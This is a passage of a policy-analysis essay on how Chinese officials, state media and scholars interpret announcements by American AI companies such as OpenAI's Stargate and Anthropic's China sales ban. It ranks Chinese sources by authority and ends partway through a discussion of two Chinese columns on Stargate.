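# How Chinese Officials, State Media and Experts Read American AI Company Announcements

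## The American announcements and the question of who is speaking

American AI companies publish many statements that touch on China, including investment plans, bans on Chinese customers, policy advice for Washington and warnings about AI. Officials, journalists, scholars and engineers in China read these statements and have to work out whose intentions they express. A company may be looking after its own sales or doing the US government's work, and the wording often fits both. Here, attribution means deciding who is behind a statement and why they made it.

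On 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office, President Donald Trump appeared at the White House with Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank and Sam Altman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He announced Stargate, a new company that would invest at least 500 billion dollars in AI data centres in the United States. In his *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025), Trump called China a competitor and promised emergency declarations so that the builders could get electricity. Ellison told Trump the project would be impossible without him, Son said the partners would not have decided on it if Trump had lost the election, and Altman said much the same.

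The money, though, was private. *Announcing The Stargate Project* (OpenAI, 2025) named four initial equity funders: SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi. Ellison said that ten buildings were already going up in Texas. Nover, in *What Stargate means for Donald Trump, OpenAI, and Silicon Valley*, noted reports that the deal had been in the works for months before Trump took office, and quoted Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, who thought the event was mostly about "branding it with the White House imprimatur". The president's script also had more than one author. Trump told the room "I didn't say it. They did" when he reached a line calling the project a declaration of confidence in America under a new president.

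A reader in Beijing therefore saw a head of state announce private companies' investment, partly in the companies' own words, and name China as he did so. OpenAI's own text also mixed corporate and national purposes, describing the data centres as infrastructure "for OpenAI" and, a few lines later, as a strategic capability to protect the national security of America and its allies. American accounts of the event also differed. CBS News's *Trump announces up to $500 billion in private sector AI infrastructure investment* (2025) put the private money in its headline, while a White House post reproduced in AIN's *OpenAI, SoftBank, and Oracle launch Stargate* (2025) credited Trump with having "unveiled" an American investment. S&P Global, in *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025), thought OpenAI had picked the day to exploit the political publicity.

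### The announcements

Stargate is the earliest of eight episodes that Chinese readers had to interpret between January 2025 and September 2026.

- **21 January 2025:** Trump and the companies announce Stargate.
- **March 2025:** OpenAI sends the White House its proposals for the administration's AI Action Plan.
- **May 2025:** OpenAI launches OpenAI for Countries, an offer to build data centres with foreign governments as "democratic AI", its name for AI built on US-led infrastructure and democratic values.
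- **4 September 2025:** Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, bars companies in which Chinese firms hold more than half the ownership, wherever they operate.
- **23 February 2026:** Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of illicit distillation, which means training their own models on Claude's outputs without permission.
- **27 February 2026:** A Pentagon deadline passes without Anthropic's agreement to unrestricted lawful use of Claude.
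- **14 May 2026:** Anthropic publishes a policy paper on how the US should keep its lead over China.
- **12 September 2026:** Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publishes an essay calling on AI companies to slow down.

The ownership ban and the distillation accusation directly affect Chinese companies. The March 2025 proposals and the May 2026 paper advise American policymakers about China, so Chinese readers are not their intended audience.

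### What ties the companies to Washington

OpenAI and Anthropic are private companies, and no ministry appoints their managers. Their separation from the government is otherwise less clear, mostly because the companies themselves have sought influence.

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that technology companies have used the fear of China to win contracts and looser rules. In 2017, it recounts, Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly human-level AI) and that OpenAI needed billions in public funding to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's March 2025 proposals mentioned China more than 30 times and tied every request to it, including one for looser copyright rules on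 training data. The article is making a case, though it acknowledges that some advocates of the race are sincere. The payments it lists are easier to check. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Altman personally. In August 2025, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million for candidates friendly to the industry.

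People, as well as money, move between the AI industry and the US government. Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's senior AI appointees, had been a managing director at Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers and holds defence contracts. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, came from Andreessen Horowitz. AI companies also give the government information. In February 2026, according to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that employees of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had found ways round OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' outputs.

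Government contracts give the state some influence over AI companies in return. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the data company Palantir won military contracts worth up to $10 billion. The Anthropic case suggests how far that influence can go and where it may end. 金 (2026), in a Chinese-language book about Amodei, writes that the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful" uses of Claude, and that Amodei left the document unsigned as the deadline ran out. By May, Sherwood News was describing an "existential legal battle" between Anthropic and the US government.

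Export controls are the government's limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking tools or AI models abroad. Only the government can impose them, but companies lobby over them and want opposite things. Anthropic wants tighter controls. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has called the controls misguided, and a trade body representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also opposed strengthening them. According to Transformer, the Biden administration was closer to Anthropic's view, and David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, was closer to Nvidia's. Anyone in 2025 who took each company's statement for US policy would have concluded that the US had two incompatible policies.

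Presidential endorsement is the most visible of the ties and probably the least reliable guide to who is speaking. Trump hosted the Stargate announcement at the White House, but within hours Elon Musk, then his adviser and also the owner of a rival AI company, said publicly that the partners did not have the money. Amodei's essay of September 2026 got no White House event. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that heads of other large AI companies had joined his call for a slowdown. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) noted that Trump spent the following days posting about winning the AI race.

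### Five attributions and what would test them

| Attribution | What it claims | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government intent | The statement expresses or carries out US state strategy | Officials ordered, funded or drafted it; rival companies act in step | The company opposes current policy, or officials disown the statement |
| Commercial interest | The statement serves sales, valuation, regulatory position or a fight with competitors | The company stands to gain, and its line shifts when its market does | The company gives up revenue and gets nothing back |
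| Dual purpose | One statement serves the business and state strategy together | Both sides gain, and neither motive alone explains the wording or the timing | The two interests part ways and the company follows only one |
| State coercion | The company speaks or acts under pressure from its government | A threat comes first and the company's position moves afterwards | The company held the position before the threat, or refuses and keeps refusing |
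| Sincere belief | The speaker thinks the statement is true and important | The line holds for years, under different presidents, at a cost | The speaker drops it once it becomes expensive |

The table has no row for ideology because it raises the further question of whose ideology it is. A phrase like "democratic AI" could be a doctrine of the American state, a belief that executives hold themselves, or a slogan for selling data centres.

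The five are hard to tell apart because most evidence fits several of them. In a 1968 article on how states misread one another, the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that people tend to overlook that evidence consistent with their own theory may also be consistent with others. His example is the German attack on Norway in 1940. The British and Norwegians had detected the German ships but expected them to try to break out into the Atlantic, and the ships' early course fit both that and an invasion. Only information that one of the two theories cannot explain helps to choose between them, and there was none while the routes coincided.

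When Anthropic announced its ownership ban in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), it wrote that AI companies should make sure their technology serves "US and allied strategic interests", which fits government intent. It also wrote that Chinese-controlled companies could use Claude to compete with American ones, which fits commercial interest. An Anthropic executive put the lost revenue at "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). That loss may be evidence against a commercial motive, but the company could also have accepted it to gain goodwill in Washington or to protect its models from being copied.

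Events in 2026 help somewhat to distinguish these explanations. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published four days before the Pentagon deadline, Anthropic was still withholding Claude from China and arguing for export controls. *2028* (2026) argued for them again in May, after Anthropic's relations with the government had broken down, and The Decoder (2026) noted that the paper appeared in the middle of Trump's visit to China. If the ban was meant to win goodwill, it had failed, and Anthropic persisted anyway. This is evidence for sincere belief and against the idea that Anthropic was speaking for the administration. It doesn't exclude commercial interest, since a company that fears Chinese competitors gains from chip controls whoever is president.

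The dual-purpose reading needs the most care. Nearly every statement by a large American company serves both the company and the country, so this reading can fit almost any fact. It is useful only when the analyst specifies which part of a statement each motive explains.

The action a Chinese reader takes or recommends often shows whether they attribute an announcement to the company or to the US government, though not whether that attribution is correct. A ministry that responds to a company's ban by protesting to Washington treats the ban as an act of state, while a columnist who tells customers to find another supplier treats it as a business decision, regardless of the column's wording.

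### Jervis on seeing a rival as more coordinated than it is

Jervis proposed in the same article that actors tend to see others' behaviour as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is, which is a reason to expect errors in that direction. He expanded the argument in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976, new edition 2017).

Jervis's explanation is mostly about information. A government knows its own quarrels, its botched instructions and the bargains behind its policies. It sees mainly the resulting policies of a foreign government, so it constructs a rational plan that would have led to them, even though it knows that no such account could explain its own decisions. In the late 1880s, for example, the American and German governments were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the spot behaved provocatively. Each government assumed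 that its own agents were following orders and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy. A government can also mistake the part of another government it hears from most for the whole. Jervis suggests that America's NATO allies may have overestimated Washington's commitment to a shared nuclear force because they dealt mostly with the officials who favoured it.

The CIA taught the idea to its own analysts. In *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect* (1999), the agency's Center for the Study of Intelligence attributed the bias to the appeal of a coherent story. It said that accidents, blunders and bargaining between offices make for a poor narrative, and that evidence of them tends to surface only years later.

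Jervis was writing about governments, and a private company is further from the centre than a consul in Samoa. His argument still seems to apply to companies, since he observed the same tendency in labour disputes, where each side may wrongly suppose that a headquarters controls the other, and in the US House of Representatives, where each party thinks the other is more united. He also held that people's experience of their own political system shapes what they see in others, which could matter a lot here. Margaret Pearson and her co-authors have described how China's party-state treats private and state capital in ways that obscure the boundary between state and firm, and how this makes other countries feel less secure. Anthropic justified its ban on those grounds, arguing that Chinese companies cannot easily refuse their government. A reader who has spent a career among such companies might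 well assume that American ones work the same way.

If Jervis's hypothesis is right, Chinese writers should attribute company statements to Washington even when it had no part in them, and should overlook the disputes between Anthropic and Nvidia, or between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Those who know more about American politics should make these mistakes less often. If Chinese writers routinely distinguish the company from the state, that would be evidence against the hypothesis. It would be stronger evidence against it if they saw only corporate greed where the company and the government had coordinated.

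Any such test faces two complications. First, some American announcements, including Stargate's launch, are coordinated, and a reader who notices this is right. Second, Jervis writes about what people believe, while the evidence from China is mostly what people publish. A newspaper may describe a company as a tool of Washington because its editors think so, or because the description is useful to them. The bias Jervis describes can also affect anyone who studies "the Chinese view" as if a single mind held it. Yarhi-Milo (2013) compared theories of how observers judged Soviet intentions, and examined political leaders and intelligence services separately because the two can filter the same signals differently. A foreign ministry spokesperson in Beijing and an engineer at a Chinese AI laboratory differ at least as much as those two groups do.

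## Who speaks in China, and how much weight the words carry

In December 2016 Donald Trump, then president-elect, spoke by phone with Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen. In its headline on the Chinese reaction, The Guardian reported that "state media" had urged China to plan to take Taiwan by force. The term referred to a single editorial in the Global Times, a nationalist daily under the People's Daily group. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) gave this as an example of a common mistake, in which foreign reporters on short deadlines quote the first Chinese source to react and readers assume its opinion is China's.

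Readers of Chinese comment on American AI companies can mistake one commentator's view for the government's. When a foreign ministry spokesperson blames Washington for a company's ban on Chinese customers, the Chinese government has publicly taken the position that the ban reflects US government intent. The same claim in a Global Times column is only the columnist's interpretation.

### A ranking by institution

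Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst and a scholar of Chinese elite politics, ranks texts by where their issuers sit in the institutional hierarchy. Michael Swaine published her explanation in *Chinese Leadership and Elite Responses to the U.S. Pacific Pivot* (2012). An editorial in People's Daily represents the view of the paper and therefore of the Communist Party's Central Committee, which sponsors it. The Xinhua news agency's output is official because the agency is the mouthpiece of the State Council, China's cabinet. Miller does not call Xinhua's commentary authoritative, however, because it does not represent the agency's view as an institution. She regards the Global Times as a commercial outlet that does not represent People's Daily, even though it is subordinate to that paper.

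| Source | Who controls it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' speeches and articles | The party leadership | Authoritative, rising with the speaker's rank |
| Foreign and commerce ministry statements and answers | The ministry | Authoritative, though an answer at a briefing ranks lowest |
| People's Daily editorials and "commentator articles" | The Central Committee | Authoritative |
| People's Daily articles under institutional pen names | Departments of the paper or the party | Quasi-authoritative |
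| Xinhua commentary | The State Council | Official, but not authoritative |
| Science and Technology Daily | The Ministry of Science and Technology | Its editorials speak for the paper, well below People's Daily |
| Global Times editorials | The People's Daily group, as a business | Non-authoritative |
| Think-tank and university papers | The institute, sometimes under a ministry | Non-authoritative |
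| Signed opinion pieces | The author and the editor | Non-authoritative |
| Experts quoted in news reports | The reporter, who picks the expert and the quotation | Non-authoritative |
| Commercial technology media | Private owners, under state censorship | Non-authoritative |

Swaine and Miller did not cover technology media or Science and Technology Daily, so the rows for those sources extend their rule. The non-authoritative rows are also only loosely ranked. A paper by a minister's adviser may matter more than a Global Times editorial, but neither commits the government to anything.

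Government statements also follow a hierarchy. A statement in the name of the Chinese government outranks one from the foreign ministry, which outranks a spokesperson's statement, and an answer at the daily briefing ranks lowest. When a spokesperson comments on OpenAI or Anthropic at a briefing, a journalist has usually chosen the subject, so the comment is weak evidence that the ministry cares about it. Export controls are much better evidence of how Beijing sees a dispute than a reply to a reporter. In 2023, for example, the commerce ministry and the customs administration put controls on gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking.

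### Sorting the texts

Swaine collects Chinese comment on an American move, sorts it into authoritative, quasi-authoritative and non-authoritative texts, and compares the three groups with each other and with the timing of American actions. In 2012 he applied this method to the Obama administration's "pivot" of attention and forces to Asia. He found only a handful of authoritative or quasi-authoritative texts that explicitly addressed it, compared with about a hundred non-authoritative ones in party, military and government media. Officials were restrained, and almost all of their comments were replies at press conferences. Other writers were blunter, and many said the United States was trying to hold China down. Relatively few mentioned American domestic politics as a cause.

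Jervis's hypothesis predicts that last finding, since most of these writers explained the pivot as strategy, where an American might also have pointed to an election. But the harsher writers didn't recommend harsher policy, and almost nobody in any category argued that China should work energetically against the pivot. A Chinese newspaper article that alleges hostile motives is therefore a poor guide to what its author wants China to do, let alone to what the government will do.

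Swaine thought senior officials had very likely received instructions not to comment, partly because the party was about to change its leadership. If he was right, a ministry's silence about an American announcement doesn't necessarily mean the ministry is indifferent to it.

Paul Godwin and Alice Miller used the same hierarchy to follow a dispute over time. They tracked leaders' statements, official protests and People's Daily commentary to see whether a complaint was coming from higher levels and in harsher language. Before China attacked Vietnam in February 1979, regional officials made the first protests over border incidents in July 1978. People's Daily published its first authoritative comment on the border in September and an editorial in November. In late December, it said in another editorial that China's forbearance was limited. The same method can be applied to complaints about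 American AI companies. If a complaint appears only in answers at briefings, the state has put little of its authority behind it.

The middle category, quasi-authoritative sources, is the least settled. People's Daily prints articles signed "Zhong Sheng", a pen name that sounds like "voice of the centre" and that the paper's international department appears to use. Swaine called these articles quasi-authoritative in 2012. According to The China Project, a later paper of his demoted them to "at best" a more prominent kind of non-authoritative source, but he returned to the older label in *Chinese Views of U.S. Decline* (2021). A reading based only on Zhong Sheng articles should probably count as informed opinion from inside the party press.

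Chinese media have also changed a great deal since analysts developed these habits. Miller acknowledges that her colleagues doubt whether the old methods still work, but argues that the premises behind them hold. She may well be right about leadership politics and foreign policy. The method is less useful for AI, where much of the comment comes from scholars, columnists and technology writers. Analysts can use it to show that these people do not speak for the state, but it is little help in deciding which of them are worth reading.

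### One Global Times page, sorted

Suppose the Global Times runs a news story about an American AI company that has just barred Chinese customers. Its parts would be typical of such stories, and each would carry a different weight.

- The headline says that Washington is using the company to contain China. An editor wrote it, and it commits only the paper.
- A foreign ministry spokesperson, quoted from the previous day's briefing, opposes the "politicisation" of technology. This is authoritative, at the lowest rank. The ministry's own transcript is the better source, because it includes the question and whatever the reporter cut.
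- A professor at Fudan University says the ban shows American anxiety. This is one scholar's opinion, and the reporter may have called him because he could be relied on to give it.
- An unnamed industry insider says Chinese users will switch to domestic models. Nobody can check who this is or what he sells.
- A link leads to the paper's editorial, which speaks for the Global Times as an institution and for nobody above it.

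On this page, the headline and perhaps the editorial attribute the announcement to US government intent. The spokesperson has not endorsed that reading. An objection to politicisation could be aimed at the company, the White House or both, so a foreign report that "China accuses Washington of using AI firms" would have presented the newspaper's headline as the ministry's position. The insider's remark is closer to a commercial explanation, which shows that a single page can attribute an announcement to two different motives.

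Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist who studies Chinese nationalism, told The China Project that early non-authoritative pieces indicate the domestic pressure the government may face, but that the government was allowing this pressure to exist. Such pieces also show the limits of acceptable debate, especially when a censor later deletes one.

### The scholars who recur

A few institutions supply much of the expert comment on American technology policy, and they differ in how close they are to the state.

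The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is a large think tank in Beijing. Swaine describes it as affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Czin and Matthias go further in *Occidental Fall*, calling it the ministry's "in-house think-tank". Jonathan Czin is a former CIA analyst who directed China policy at the National Security Council, so he is in a position to know. Neither article offers evidence for the link, but it seems safe to treat CICIR as part of the ministry's system.

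An article by a CICIR researcher doesn't necessarily reflect the ministry's view. In 2019 Sun Chenghao, then a researcher there, wrote in the Global Times that talk of Western decline was an oversimplification. A year later his colleague Niu Xinchun argued in the same paper that nothing could yet replace the liberal international order. Both articles departed from the usual line on the United States. A report that CICIR issues in its own name deserves more weight than an article by one of its staff.

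Tsinghua University in Beijing has two centres whose scholars often comment on AI and security. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, founded the Center for International Security and Strategy. Xue Lan, an outside adviser to the State Council, heads the Institute for AI International Governance. Both centres belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and other countries. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that the network's listed address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and that its leaders credibly claimed government support, although the exact relationship was unclear. The Tsinghua scholars are in roughly the same position. They have access to officials but can't make commitments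 for the government, and they meet foreigners often enough to distinguish Anthropic from the White House.

Fudan is a state university in Shanghai, but an affiliation with it is little evidence of official backing on its own. Shen Yi, who directs its research centre on cyberspace governance, used the Global Times to present the 2020 American election as a sign of political decay. He is a regular voice in the nationalist press, but that does not make him an official spokesman.

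Foreign analysts often give such scholars too much weight. Swaine criticised the American strategist Rush Doshi for calling a claim by the professor Jin Canrong a "major declaration" without explaining why, and for using it as evidence of what the leadership believed. Swaine's article also found that Chinese scholars' views vary, which anyone who quotes only the most hawkish will miss.

### Published line and private belief

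Even a correctly classified text may express a sincere belief, promote a line to domestic readers or send a message to Washington. *Authoritarian propaganda campaigns on foreign affairs* argues that domestic and foreign aims can complement each other, so treating these explanations as rivals, as writers often do, is frequently a mistake.

The debate over American decline shows how hard it is to infer what Chinese leaders believe from published texts. In 2021 Swaine could find no public text in which Xi Jinping clearly used the slogan that the East is rising and the West declining, though he allowed that Xi might have used it in internal meetings. Xi did use it in a 2023 speech to new members of the Central Committee. That speech was the best evidence on the question, but outsiders did not have it until the party journal Qiushi published it nearly two years later, in January 2025.

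The speech has the highest rank a Chinese text can have, but it doesn't settle what Xi thinks. Czin and Matthias note that he seems to have been trying to motivate a new leadership team. They conclude that officials find the idea of American decline both true and useful, but Asia Society's *How Does Beijing Read U.S. Power* leaves open whether Xi privately holds the view or only uses it. China's behaviour doesn't settle the question either. Some American analysts had expected the belief to make China more aggressive, but for several years it mostly did not, perhaps because a declining power can still retaliate.

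Czin and Matthias also compare Chinese writers on decline to a doctor who gives the same diagnosis whatever the symptoms. These writers say the United States is clinging to hegemony when it acts abroad and losing hegemony when it withdraws. The same check works for commentary on company announcements. If a writer credits Washington both when Anthropic supports chip controls and when it quarrels with the Pentagon, readers learn about his theory but very little about Anthropic.

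Research on Chinese public opinion gives some idea of what officials gain or risk with their words. Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran two survey experiments in China on territorial and maritime disputes, reported in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*. They showed different groups different versions of a situation and compared whether respondents approved of the government's performance. One experiment used a hypothetical scenario, and the other selectively reminded people of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had first explicitly threatened to use force, but they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that turned out to be empty.

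Li and Chen (2018) also found, in experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, that respondents substantially disapproved of empty threats and commitments because they damage China's international reputation. The two results are consistent if a government loses support only for breaking specific promises. Applied to AI, this means that a spokesperson who deplores "technological hegemony" risks almost nothing at home. Naming a countermeasure against an American company is more informative, because there is more to lose by not carrying it out.

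Blaming Washington may also make it harder for Chinese officials to do nothing. Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, used two survey experiments and a quasi-experiment to show that leaders who invoke a foreign provocation face more disapproval if they then fail to act tough. By this logic, an official who describes a company's ban as an attack by the US government raises the question of what China will do about it, which the official could avoid by calling the ban a company's mistake. So a ministry could play down Washington's role even if it thought Washington was involved.

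This is an extrapolation, since none of these experiments covered AI companies, and public anger over losing access to a chatbot is presumably weaker than anger over an island. *Can China Back Down?*, which tested a hypothetical conflict with Japan, also suggests that leaders could defuse public pressure by threatening economic sanctions, accepting United Nations mediation or invoking China's peaceful identity.

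Newspapers have their own reasons to prefer a hostile reading. *Does Negative Propaganda against Foreign Rivals Cultivate Regime-Stabilizing Attitudes?* analysed more than 800,000 posts by Chinese state-affiliated media on the social network Weibo and found that derogatory coverage of foreign rivals was consistently common. Its survey experiment suggested that such coverage turns people against democratic reform by making them fear it, but does not necessarily raise support for the government. Editors also write for people who already largely agree with them. The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity*, which surveyed 2,506 people between October 2025 and January 2026, found that the Chinese public saw the United States as a threat to China's security, though one with which China might cooperate.

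Censorship can also limit criticism of American leaders. The China Project cited a leaked order, reportedly from the week before Trump's first inauguration, that required media to use only Xinhua copy on US–China relations and banned unauthorised criticism of him. Such leaks are hard to authenticate, and there is no evidence that the order still applied in 2025. But under a rule like that, an editor who wanted to attack an American AI project would have been safer criticising the company than the president.

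For these reasons, statements that carry little risk for the government are weak evidence. Weiss (2013) argued in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* that a decision to allow or stop anti-foreign protests is informative because protests are risky for the government and damaging to repress. Printing an editorial against OpenAI carries no comparable risk.

### How an expert's reading can reach policy

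A non-authoritative text can still matter if an official adopts its argument. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, describes policymaking as a funnel. A real-world problem passes through party ideology, then a "world of ideas" where academics, think tanks, journalists and companies argue over it, and finally the bureaucracies that write the rules.

The best-documented case is China's regulation of generative AI. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, published a draft in April 2023 that required developers to guarantee that all training data and outputs were true and accurate, which no developer could do. Scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes. Baidu, which had just released a chatbot, quietly lobbied for similar changes. The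 final version in July reflected many of these suggestions.

Singer and Sheehan also give reasons to think the leadership was already inclined to do what the scholars recommended. ChatGPT had shown that China was behind, growth had slumped, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023. The leadership wanted its AI companies to catch up and was willing to give up some control. The scholars probably shaped the details of a loosening that economic trouble had already made attractive, but their influence is hard to measure because Baidu was also lobbying.

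It was also a domestic rule with a public draft, so outsiders could compare the draft with the final version. There is no public draft of how the foreign ministry should interpret a company like Anthropic. Singer and colleagues say that Chinese academics often serve as main channels for policy ideas and advise senior leaders, which makes it plausible that a Tsinghua scholar's view of an American company reaches an official. To show that the view had any effect, a researcher would need to find the same argument later in a ministry's answer or a leader's speech, preferably in wording distinctive enough to rule out coincidence.

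### What gets lost in English

Readers who rely on English miss some of the clues to how much authority a Chinese text carries. "Zhong Sheng" looks like a person's name in English because the pun that marks it as an institution's pen name is lost. A "commentator article" speaks for People's Daily, but the English term sounds like one writer's column, which wouldn't speak for any institution. Machine translation doesn't show when a phrase is an official formula.

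Chinese state outlets vet their English translations of leaders' remarks, so the translations are authoritative, but they sometimes differ from the Chinese in ways that matter. English editions are also written for foreigners. If the claim that a company's announcement reflects US government intent appears in the English Global Times but nowhere in Chinese, it looks more like a message to Washington than a line for domestic readers. Similarly, a scholar's English op-ed is weak evidence of what he tells his colleagues.

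Even an organization's name can differ between English and Chinese. The AI safety network based at Tsinghua is called the China AI Safety and Development Association in English, but its Chinese name translates more literally as the China AI Development and Safety Research Network, with development first.

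## Government strategy or private venture: the readings of Stargate

The Global Times published two reports on Stargate within a few hours of each other. In the English report, analysts described Washington's plan to dominate AI. The Chinese report was mostly about whether the companies had the money.

### Two editions of one newspaper

The English article, Global Times' *US' $500 billion AI infrastructure investment to intensify global competition* (2025), began with Trump announcing the investment and named OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle only in the third paragraph. The reporter paired the investment with Trump's decision the day before to revoke a Biden order on the risks of AI. Unnamed analysts then took this "series of moves" as evidence that the administration was determined to extend America's lead. Unlike the revocation, the investment was a decision by companies, and it became part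 of a government series mainly because Trump had announced it.

Tian Feng, a former head of the Chinese AI company SenseTime's research institute, made the strongest claims. He told the paper that Washington knew China was catching up and saw a three-to-five-year "window of opportunity" to take over the world market and pull further ahead. He thought one ultimate purpose was to monopolize global technical standards. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, was more cautious. He said nobody could rule out further restrictions on Chinese AI companies, but he expected Washington to need China's cooperation on AI safety.

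Neither man said how a set of Texan data centres would produce a monopoly over standards. The article quoted Trump as wanting to keep the industry "in this country", which concerns where the data centres are built. Tian's claim requires a government effort to spread American AI abroad. There was one by July, when the administration set out to promote American AI globally in its AI Action Plan. That supports Tian's account of US policy, but not of Stargate.

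The Chinese report was by Ni Hao (2025), in *松绑人工智能监管,面临多个现实挑战,特朗普公布5000亿美元AI投资计划*. Ni also gave America's global lead as the aim of the project, but he spent most of his space on doubts, nearly all of them from the American press:

- Bloomberg asked where SoftBank would find the money. The company held 3.8 trillion yen in cash and equivalents, roughly 24 billion dollars, and its chief executive had promised to put 100 billion to work immediately.
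- CNN recalled that Trump had stood beside the electronics maker Foxconn in 2017 to announce a 10-billion-dollar factory in Wisconsin with 13,000 jobs. By 2021 Foxconn had cut this to 672 million dollars and fewer than 1,500 jobs.
- The Wall Street Journal described executives flocking to Trump's Florida estate after the election to build relationships that would help their businesses. A Republican lawyer for technology companies told the paper that they feared years of challenges to their acquisitions.
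- The Associated Press traced the plan back to the Biden years.

Together, these points support a commercial reading, in which the companies wanted a friendly president, who in turn wanted an impressive number. Ni did not state that conclusion. The only Chinese analyst he cited, Chen Xing of Caitong Securities, focused instead on government policy, saying that Trump had built up technology at home in his first term before imposing sanctions abroad.

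The scepticism in the Chinese edition was largely translated from American sources, but Ni chose which articles to use, so it may still have been sincere. Quoting foreign media is also a fairly safe way for a Chinese reporter to express doubt about a president whom Beijing was trying not to offend.

Elon Musk's attack on the project got similar treatment. Yan Peiyun (2025), in *马斯克公开质疑特朗普5000亿美元“星际之门”AI投资项目*, reported on the Huanqiu website that Musk had said SoftBank had secured less than 10 billion dollars. The article included Altman's denial and his hint that Musk was upset because Stargate would compete with his own AI company. It also cited the news site Axios's view that this was one of the most public disagreements yet between Musk and Trump. Within two days of the launch, Chinese readers could therefore see a presidential adviser, apparently with a business interest, attacking a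 project the president had just announced. This makes it hard to read Stargate as part of a single American plan.

### Plain reports and official silence

State media reported the launch without interpreting it. Xinhua's *Trump announces 500 bln USD AI infrastructure investment in U.S* (2025) described an investment "from OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle". *特朗普宣布!建立一家新公司,专注推动美国人工智能基础设施建设* (Xu, 2025), from the state broadcaster CCTV, also named the three companies as the investors. No People's Daily or Xinhua commentary on the launch has been found, but commentaries are easier to miss than ministry briefings, so this is only moderately good evidence that none was published.

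The ministries' transcripts are firmer evidence. The foreign ministry held four briefings between the announcement and the Spring Festival break, on 22, 23, 24 and 27 January, and Stargate came up in none of them. On 22 January, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on January 22, 2025* (2025), reporters asked about tariffs, the Panama Canal and a hotel fire in Turkey. The closest question was Bloomberg's, about whether Ellison might buy TikTok. People's Daily, Xinhua, CCTV and the Global Times each asked at least one question over the four days, but none asked about Stargate. The commerce ministry's *Ministry of Commerce Holds Regular Press Conference (January 23, 2025)* (2025) covers electric bicycles, tariffs and TikTok, but not Stargate.

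A week earlier, when the Biden administration issued new export controls on AI, a foreign ministry spokesperson accused the United States of abusing such controls "to maliciously suppress China" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on January 14, 2025*, 2025). The contrast with the ministry's response to Stargate might suggest, but does not establish, that Beijing regarded the controls as an act of state and Stargate as a business deal.

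The contrast can't show much, because the export rule cut China off from chips while Stargate took nothing away from China, so Beijing had less to protest even if Washington was behind the project. Beijing was also being careful with the new president. Vice President Han Zheng had just attended the inauguration as Xi Jinping's special representative, and on 22 January Mao Ning blamed a recent round of sanctions on "the Biden administration" by name. The record shows only that the Chinese government did not publicly describe Stargate as US government strategy.

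### Zhu Shuai and Li Zheng

Two signed columns on the Huanqiu opinion pages, published about three months apart, come closer to a real disagreement.

In early February, Zhu Shuai (2025) described Stargate in *美国能否打开“星际之门”存在变数* as a major strategic measure by the United States in AI. The column identifies him only as someone who works in science and technology. He wrote of "Washington's" 500-billion-dollar gamble and set out to explain what "the American side" wanted from it. He named the companies that were paying in his first sentence, but attributed the project to the state because the government was supporting it by promising emergency declarations and revoking Biden's safety order.

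American officials, he wrote, had made clear that Stargate was meant to secure global leadership in AI and keep the technology on American soil. He reasoned that a government that wants to keep technology at home will probably tighten export controls on chips and algorithms. He concluded that its final aim must be to dominate AI governance and technical standards, and to weaken its competitors' say in them.

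The evidence for the first step is decent, but OpenAI's own announcement also promised American leadership, so Zhu may have attributed to officials a message that was partly the company's. The later steps are conjecture. Zhu also mentioned that OpenAI had repeatedly blamed product delays on a shortage of computing power. Such a shortage is an ordinary commercial reason to build data centres, but Zhu listed relieving it as a benefit of the project without considering that it might be the motive.

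Zhu read the announcement as an expression of state strategy, but he was less sure that the plan would work. He thought DeepSeek's cheap and capable model had just shown that no one country or company could decide how AI develops, and he repeated Musk's doubts about the money. In his headline, he said only that it was uncertain whether America could open the "Stargate".

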